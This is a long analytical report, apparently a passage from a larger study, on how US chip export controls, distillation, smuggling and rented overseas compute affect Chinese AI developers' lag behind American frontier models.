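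They could matter much more in the later rounds, when a developer teaches the model to reason, write code and act as an agent. These rounds need fewer but better examples. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the later rounds would take 55 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing by late 2026, up from 5 per cent in early 2024. CNAS (2026) argues that distillation also moves some of the work onto American machines, so Chinese developers can save their scarce chips for other uses. Once one Chinese company has learned from an American model, others can learn from that company's model without using the American one.

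Thezvi's impression of Kimi K3 fits this account. He calls the model "somewhat distilled" and thinks Moonshot is closer to the frontier in the later rounds than in the first stage.

Hacking tests give mixed evidence of copying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly at exploits, presumably because American companies block most such requests, so anyone copying their models collects few good examples. But GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, the opposite of what distillation should produce if this explanation is right. If Z.AI's next model really did match Mythos Preview at building exploits, it probably did so without much access to Mythos, which would suggest that Z.AI relied on its own work or on lessons from less restricted American models.

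Chinese engineers have also invented things. DeepSeek published the trial-and-error method behind R1, and academic groups soon reproduced its basic effect in small models without using OpenAI's answers. Legal purchase is a third explanation, besides copying and invention. The House committees complain that American companies are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models, and Qian reports that Chinese laboratories buy specialised data and practice environments for their models.

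Distillation has probably shortened Chinese models' lag, most of all for developers that used it on a large scale, but building these models also took capable engineers and a great deal of computing power.

### Stolen trade secrets

Distillation requires only access to a model, while trade secret theft involves taking confidential files. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The files described the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers, information that cannot be obtained by querying a model. In October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities over trade secrets.

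American politicians often call both Ding's conduct and training a model on a competitor's answers theft, but the law treats them differently. Ding broke a criminal statute. A customer who trains a competing model on a chatbot's answers breaks the seller's terms of service, but it is less clear whether they break any law. Using false identities might make it fraud. Congress may settle the question. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft* (2026).

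### What the answer changes

If Chinese companies stay close mainly by copying, American companies can do much to widen the gap themselves. They can check customers' identities, share lists of suspicious accounts, hide more of their models' reasoning, or wait longer before selling their best models. These measures cost them money and annoy honest customers. The measures also have to stop nearly every attempt, because once one company releases a successful copy with open weights, others can use it to train their own models. If China depends on copying, it would find it hard to overtake the United States, and it would soon run short of new things to copy if American companies slowed down.

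If Chinese companies stay close mainly through their own research, closing false accounts would achieve little. Washington would then have to rely on limiting China's access to chips, on faster American progress, or on an agreement with Beijing. A pause by American companies alone would be riskier, because Chinese research would continue without them. If the advantage comes from data bought legally, Washington would need a rule on what American suppliers may sell.

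A crackdown on distillation would help show how much Chinese models rely on copying. Ahmed reports that chip controls and such a crackdown together could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. If the lag grew from six months to nine while China's chip supply stayed the same, copying would have been shortening the lag by about three months.

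## How American chip controls work

American chip controls are meant to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. Jake Sullivan explained the reasoning in a speech on 16 September 2022, which called for "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Washington had previously used what he called a "sliding scale", under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead, so China could buy better chips as American ones improved. Under a fixed limit, each new American chip widens the gap between what American companies use and what Chinese companies may buy, unless Washington raises the limit.

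BIS applies the controls through licences. An exporter may need one because of the product and its destination, the buyer, or the buyer's intended use. BIS can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, without issuing a public rule. Most of the chips are made in Taiwan, so the controls depend on the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which BIS claims authority over what TSMC makes with American software and machines.

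### The first limits, October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and goods meant for supercomputers. The rule also restricted the supply of chipmaking tools and American engineers' help to Chinese factories that made the more advanced kinds of chip.

An AI chip needed a licence only if it met two thresholds. Its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it worked on, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds. It did 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

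Nvidia responded by slowing the links. Its H800 did as much arithmetic as the H100, the best chip it then sold, and scored more than three times the limit on the first test. But the H800's links ran at 400 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

### Total processing performance, and why Nvidia built the H20

A year later BIS dropped the test of link speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set limits on a chip's total processing performance, or TPP:

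TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. The formula doubles it because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations. Manufacturers usually advertise the doubled figure, which can be multiplied directly by the bit length to get TPP. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the TPP is nearly the same.

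BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have split one forbidden chip into several small permitted ones and sold them as a set. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92.

Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* calls the band below those limits the "gray zone". Sellers had to notify BIS before exporting chips in this band to China. It covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

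The H20 does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9. Both figures keep it out of the gray zone, and Nvidia could have made the chip only about 1 per cent faster before having to notify anyone.

| Nvidia chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Licence needed since 2022 |
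| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | Licence needed; BIS has considered each case since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal |

Total processing performance (TPP) does not account for memory. Nvidia took advantage of this with the H20, which was poor for training frontier models but good for running them. The H20 can do only 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic, but it reads its memory nearly 20 per cent faster. A chip running a model has to read the model's weights from memory as it produces each token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic once training is over.

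According to Mondaq, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also extended the licence requirement beyond China in 2023, to 43 countries through which chips might pass. It also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters in China, so a Chinese company could no longer buy the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore without one. Some exporters later doubted that the headquarters rule still applied, but BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. A companion rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered more chipmaking tools.

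### Memory, tools and contract factories

The December 2024 rules targeted China's domestic chip production. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted sales to China of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, and tightened limits on chipmaking tools. BIS also wrote two new versions of the Foreign Direct Product Rule to cover goods made abroad, and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

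A Chinese designer could still try to have its chips made in Taiwan. In 2024, TSMC discovered that processors it had made for another customer were being used in Huawei's AI chips, although Huawei had been under American restrictions for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore required contract factories to presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip. A factory can overcome the presumption if BIS trusts the designer, or if a trusted factory or packaging company attests that the finished chip is too small to matter.

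Trade talks with China also led BIS to lift one 2025 control and suspend another. That summer, BIS restricted chip-design software for a few weeks, a measure that Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) places in the "back-and-forth" of the negotiations. In September it issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) explains that a listed company could previously keep buying through a new subsidiary with a different name until BIS listed that subsidiary too. The rule had been in force for six weeks when BIS suspended it until 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register notice.

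### The Diffusion Rule

By the end of 2024, Chinese companies had less need to buy American chips because they could rent them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as one of the largest customers of several American cloud companies. He said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

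In his last week in office, Biden responded by rationing chips worldwide. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, while arms-embargoed countries could buy hardly any. Most other countries each had a default allowance of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, though approved companies could exceed it. The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models. According to JD Supra, some buyers had to promise not to pass computing power on to countries outside a favoured group, even by renting it out.

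Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It had no replacement ready, and renting chips remained largely unrestricted for another eighteen months.

### The H20: a ban, a return and a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The letter covered any chip with the H20's memory speed or link speed, which let BIS restrict strengths that TPP did not measure. Nvidia wrote off several billion dollars in inventory and orders.

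In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences after all. In August Trump confirmed that in return Nvidia would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, and that its rival AMD would do the same for its own weakened chip. The arrangement was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. The deal also suggested that Washington would sell an exception to a rule it had justified on national security grounds.

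### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales to China of the H200, whose total processing performance (TPP) is almost seven times the H20's, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, but the B200's TPP is far too high.

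The rule, as published in the Federal Register (2026), attaches several conditions to a licence:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.
- Production for China may not take capacity away from American orders.
- The buyer must not be a prohibited user or put the chips to military use, and it must screen its own customers to keep out unauthorised remote users.
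- An independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before export, to confirm that the chips are what the seller claims.

The last condition also lets the government collect revenue. Chips from Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing, and the government charges a 25 per cent tariff when they arrive. The Constitution allows this because it is a tax on imports. By May 2026, none of the chips Commerce had licensed had shipped, and Nvidia has since ended H200 sales to China.

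### The remote access rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, BIS released an interim final rule on renting remote access to advanced chips, and it took effect three days later. The rule regulates what data centres do with the chips but does not change the technical limits for them, as Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes.

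*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Rush Doshi, who worked on China in Biden's White House, attributed the rule to the scandal around Jensen Huang, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its substance, since BIS had already backed a bill with the same purpose.

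#### The limit of 12 million TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters of advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies a "significant volume" of computing power. The volume is significant if it totals more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance, a measure of chips' computing power). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

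An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so about 758 of them reach the 12 million limit. A Blackwell B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 exceed it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) makes the same calculation for the newer B300 and gets 223. It also notes that the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the current limit.

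A cluster of 758 H100s is small by frontier standards. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million hours of chip time, so a Chinese company renting 758 chips could repeat the run in about five months. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's old reporting requirement, would take more than ten years at the 400 trillion operations a second that each chip might sustain in practice. The limit therefore allows research and the training of modest models but rules out frontier training on rented chips without a licence.

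An operator could try to stay below the limit by dividing its chips among several buildings, so BIS counts "linked data centers" together. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these are sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, and digital links are enough to qualify. The test works well for training, because sites that share one large training run have to be linked. It works less well for running finished models, because a Chinese company could put a copy of its model in each of twenty small, unconnected data centres and serve different users from each.

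#### Who has to check whom

BIS now expects a company selling chips to a data centre to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers middlemen, so a company from an unrestricted country that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company counts as giving the Chinese company access to them.

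The licence requirement continues after the sale. If a data centre in Johor buys chips for Malaysian banks and later rents them to Alibaba, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and whoever holds the chips needs a licence. WilmerHale points out that this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that American companies' foreign data centres are not exempt.

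National Law Review finds that the rule's wording does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have never left the country. An American cloud company could apparently rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese customer from a data centre in Virginia without a licence, but would need one to do so from Malaysia.

A data centre in any country may go over the limit when its restricted customers use the chips solely to run a "commercial recommender system", as long as the exporter tells BIS about it. Such systems include the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in an app, but they may not generate new content. ByteDance could therefore use the exemption for TikTok's recommendations but not for its chatbots.

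#### The five countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries that now face such a requirement. BIS will consider applications case by case, weighing factors such as how well the country enforces its own controls and cooperates with American investigators. Shipments to recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS each month what it shipped, how much and to whom.

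The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Governments that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions or a lower standing in the American control system. BIS treats many buyers in the United Arab Emirates more favorably, presuming approval for most of them and exempting some by name.

The rule also tightens controls on contract factories. Chip designers from the five countries, or from countries already restricted, have fewer ways to show that their products are harmless. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate trouble for designers in Israel that BIS has not already approved.

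#### Deadlines, old rentals and the end of the Diffusion Rule

Data centres that already provide restricted companies with significant computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that miss the deadline may "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is unclear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. BIS has also not explained what happens to an operator that applies in time but has no decision by the deadline. Chips already on their way when the rule took effect have 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

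BIS also claims that some of the old rentals were already illegal. It reads its 2023 rule as covering chips exported for a data centre in which a restricted company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the computing power. It wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves. National Law Review somewhat mocks the claim, since BIS had never stated it so plainly. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deals "contestable".

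The old and new tests cover different arrangements. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 of a data centre's 10,000 H100s has only a tenth of the capacity, below the old threshold of one half, but its 15.8 million TPP exceeds the new limit. If the company instead rents 400 H100s from a data centre that has 600, it exceeds the old threshold but stays well under the new limit.

The rule formally removes the Diffusion Rule, including its country groups and its control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced chips, according to National Law Review (2026).

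### Smugglers, shell companies and a small agency

All of these limits depend on someone knowing where the chips are. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which may sell to distributors, which sell to data centres. Each company mainly knows about its own direct customers, so a smuggler needs only one buyer whose paperwork looks legitimate.

In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The buyer on paper was a supposed real estate company that had never sold a house. A month later, prosecutors in Texas described a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, in which workers replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Such cases show how smugglers work, but not how many go uncaught. A June 2025 CNAS study estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000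 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade know little about its size.

The Megaspeed case involves larger sums. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China, which Megaspeed denies. Commerce listed the company in November, but the listing stops only one named buyer. Megaspeed's owners could start another company, which was the problem the Affiliates Rule was supposed to solve.

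BIS has few people to look for such companies. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 staff and about $190 million for all export controls, including those on aircraft parts and chemicals. For a time, one export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of licence applications were stalled at the agency. The November rule brings it more applications, from data centres and from five large markets, as well as monthly reports.

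Rented computing power is harder to police than smuggled chips. An inspector at a data centre in Malaysia can find every server in place while the customer using them is in Hangzhou. The evidence of who is using the servers is in the operator's contracts and network records. Tom's Hardware reports in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* that Nvidia told data centres early in November that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from companies that are not Chinese. It doubts how well this has worked and mentions B300 chips recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom. BIS presumes the worst of a data centre that will not answer questions, which gives sellers a strong reason to ask them. But BIS still has to rely on the answers, and a Chinese company that rents through a Singaporean one with a nominal local owner may pass every check.

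## Have chip controls slowed China or hastened self-reliance?

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe how China would have developed if its companies had been free to buy any chip they could afford since October 2022. American companies own far more AI chips than Chinese ones, but they would probably be ahead even without the controls because they spend several times as much. The controls may not explain all of the rapid growth in China's chip industry since 2022 either, because ChatGPT appeared within weeks of the first rule and would have raised demand anyway. The controls can also slow China and hasten its self-reliance at the same time, since the same rule can leave DeepSeek short of chips and bring Huawei customers it would never have won otherwise.

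### The case for each side

Supporters of the controls point to how far Huawei's output trails Nvidia's. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, generously assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's total computing power would still fall from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia would be making more chips and much better ones. China's shortage would get worse as its demand kept growing.

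The Institute for Progress estimated that if Washington banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, the United States would gain 31 times as much computing power as China that year. If Washington allowed the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia was designing for China, the ratio would fall below four. The second figure depends on Beijing letting companies buy the chip in large numbers, which it may not have done.

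Critics of the controls argue that by keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China, Washington gave Huawei a protected home market that Beijing would have struggled to create without angering its own technology companies. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says the restrictions "ignited a full-stack domestic effort", in which chipmakers and researchers work together to do without Nvidia. On this view, the United States gains a few years but permanently loses the Chinese market and the power to cut off China's chip supply.

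The first argument is about the next few years and the second about the 2030s, so both could be right.

### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an estimate, based on customs records, that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself. The research firm Bernstein estimates China's AI computing power in 2025 at 14 per cent of America's, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The two estimates agree almost exactly, since 10 is about 14 per cent of 72. An older count by Epoch AI, from May 2025, put China's share of the computing power in the world's AI clusters at 15 per cent, but it used a different method, so China's share has not necessarily fallen.

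Researchers usually express such totals in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same arithmetic speed. The Institute for Progress estimates that China has 4.6 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews, a Russian site relaying the South China Morning Post. The estimate includes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. US-designed chips, which Washington began restricting five years earlier, would make up about 65 per cent of the 2027 total.

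These shares show a shortage but not its cause. Chinese companies' failed attempts to buy chips are better evidence. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned the applications without acting on them. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so those chips would have raised the Institute for Progress's total for China by about a quarter. The companies might not have bought every chip they asked for, but they evidently wanted far more than they could get.

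### What the shortage has done to developers

In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, blamed his company's difficulties on the embargo on advanced chips, not on money. By July 2026 his complaint was that factories could not make enough Chinese AI chips. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, he said the chips were only two years behind and their hardware and software were fine. He expected the shortage to last through 2028 and to ease after about five years, according to 聯合新聞網. Liang had reason to reassure investors about the quality of Huawei's chips, which DeepSeek was about to depend on, but little reason to invent a shortage.

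Several Chinese models have been late or hard to get, with varying links to the controls:

- DeepSeek delayed its R2 model in 2025 after repeated failures in training it on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei staff on site to help, and moved the training to Nvidia chips, according to the news aggregator Particle News.
- Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions after launching Kimi K3 because it was close to the limit of its servers, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.
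- Z.AI expected to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but was behind schedule. One source thought the new rule on remote access could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

DeepSeek's case is the most direct, if the account is accurate, because the company lost time trying to replace the chips that Washington had restricted. American developers have also limited use of their products when demand exceeded their computing capacity, so Moonshot's pause may have come as much from sudden popularity as from the controls. The rule can hardly have caused the original delay to GLM-5.5, since it took effect on 19 November and gives existing data centres until February to get a licence, but it may still prolong the delay. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the gap between its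 major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its computing power abroad.

Chip controls have not yet put Chinese models much further behind. They trail by about six months, although the Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has 16 times as much computing power for training AI. Distillation, better methods and leaks in the controls could each partly explain why the lag isn't larger. The lag is therefore a poor measure of how the controls have affected China's chip supply.

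### What Huawei and SMIC can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million. The gap is much larger in H100 equivalents, with 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei's share at just under 4 per cent. That is about twice the share David Feith gave Congress in June, but Huawei is still far behind Nvidia.

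Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950. SMIC makes the 950 without extreme-ultraviolet machines and fits 113 million transistors on each square millimetre, about half as many as TSMC will fit on Nvidia's next generation of chips. SMIC also has to discard a larger share of its chips than TSMC. Defects are scattered across a silicon wafer, so larger chips are more likely to contain one. Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, used two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each. For the 950, Huawei reduced the size of each piece to about 400 square millimetres, probably so that more of them would work.

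Memory limits production even more than SMIC does. Epoch AI worked out how Huawei could reach 1.5 million chips by looking for the memory each kind would need:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower kind, probably made in China |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung stacks stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
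| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

By this estimate, about a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, much of which Huawei will have used up by the end of the year. Even the Chinese portion is uncertain. Downing (2026) wrote in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume and that Huawei had not said who made its memory. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

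Huawei is moving faster than some forecasters expected. The Institute for Progress had assumed that Huawei would not have a chip to match the H200 until the last quarter of 2027. Huawei has since brought its Ascend 960DT training chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027, according to ServerNews. Chinese factories also plan to raise production of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030, 聯合新聞網 reports, though it also quotes analysts who think China needs at least ten years to build its own extreme-ultraviolet machines.

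### Doing more with fewer chips

DeepSeek had to train its V3 model on H800s with slowed links. According to the V3 paper, the company's engineers coped by reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips, and by arranging the work so that the rest kept calculating while data was on its way. They also did most of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers and used only a small fraction of the model's weights for each token. The earlier V2 paper describes a way to compress what a model has to remember about the text so far, which cut the memory needed by 93 per cent compared with DeepSeek's previous large model.

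Only the technique involving the links is clearly a response to the controls. The other methods save money on any chip, and American developers want to save money too. Kyle Chan told Congress that limited compute and capital helped push Chinese companies towards efficient models, though he also credited Beijing's priorities. When Chinese developers publish their methods, Americans benefit too, because they can apply them to more and better chips.

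Chinese companies have made real progress in replacing Nvidia's chips, mostly for running models. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) examines DeepSeek's V4, which the company optimised for Huawei's chips. Reuters reported that DeepSeek also used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the training, but neither company said which stage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham calculates that this many chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of the later training, but finds no proof that DeepSeek used them for the first and most expensive stage.

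The delivery company Meituan says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, from start to finish on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model uses about 48 billion weights per token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of thumb the run took 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations. Meituan also says its chips had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's newer chips and suggests the Ascend 910B or something similar. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of those could have finished the run in about 33 days. He considers the claim feasible, though outsiders cannot verify it. He ranks the model with small American ones such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

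Training a frontier model would take much longer on Huawei's chips than on Nvidia's. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for the main training run of a model like Kimi K3, while the same number of Nvidia's GB300s would need about five. That run may be a fifth or less of the computing a new model requires, because developers first try out many designs on smaller versions. Slower chips therefore also limit how many designs they can test. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes the resulting choice between faster progress on models now and greater resilience to sanctions later. DeepSeek seems to be choosing resilience. Singh writes in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that it plans to train V5 mainly on Ascend 950s in 2027. Other large Chinese companies still do most of their training with Nvidia's software.

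Chinese chip sales have risen sharply. Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Reuters' sources, as relayed by the Russian site CNews, said the price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000 by September because of the worldwide shortage of fast memory. The controls worsen that shortage for Huawei by forcing it to buy memory on the grey market, but they also send it more customers.

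Econometric studies don't settle the argument, because most are about export controls in general. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), Matteo Crosignani of the New York Fed and three colleagues studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones the controls did not cover, and together lost about $130 billion in market value. The study found no sign that they offset the lost business with new customers at home or in friendly countries. These findings support the critics' argument about the cost to American companies, but they don't measure the effect on Chinese AI.

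### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The paper uses two methods. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, about 280,000 H100 equivalents, and scales up that total to account for undetected smuggling, which gives a middle estimate of 530,000. The second multiplies the estimated number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle, which gives a middle estimate of 700,000.

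Each method relies on a large guess. In the first, the researchers assumed that authorities and journalists had noticed between 10 and 80 per cent of the smuggling. Nearly nine-tenths of the allegedly smuggled chips come from two cases, one involving Megaspeed and the other a group of employees at the server maker Supermicro, and both were still only allegations in April 2026. Estimates by CNAS (2025) and ChinaTalk are somewhat lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. They only weakly confirm it, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS model.

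In customs data for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

### Rented chips

Renting chips abroad probably matters more now. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The Financial Times found that companies moved more training there after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, according to Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips in China.

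Singh reports Institute for Progress data suggesting that rented computing could make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk puts the share at about a fifth in November 2026, down from its own estimate of more than a third in April, so the figure depends heavily on the model used. Rented chips are more useful than that share suggests because they sit in large clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the computing power China could use to train frontier models, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents.

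ChinaTalk also estimates that each tenth of China's rented computing power that the November rule actually stops would delay China's supply of frontier computing by just over a month by the end of 2028, and that stopping half would delay it by about six months. The effect depends heavily on the exemption for recommendation software. The operator of the two largest data-centre sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance, and BIS would have to check what that company uses the chips for.

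Smuggled and rented chips weaken the evidence that each side relies on most. Kimi K3, which critics cite as proof that the controls fail, may have been trained on chips that the controls were meant to withhold. Smuggling and renting also spared Chinese developers from having to make Huawei's chips work. If Washington now stops both, it will probably slow those developers for a few years and bring Huawei more of their business.

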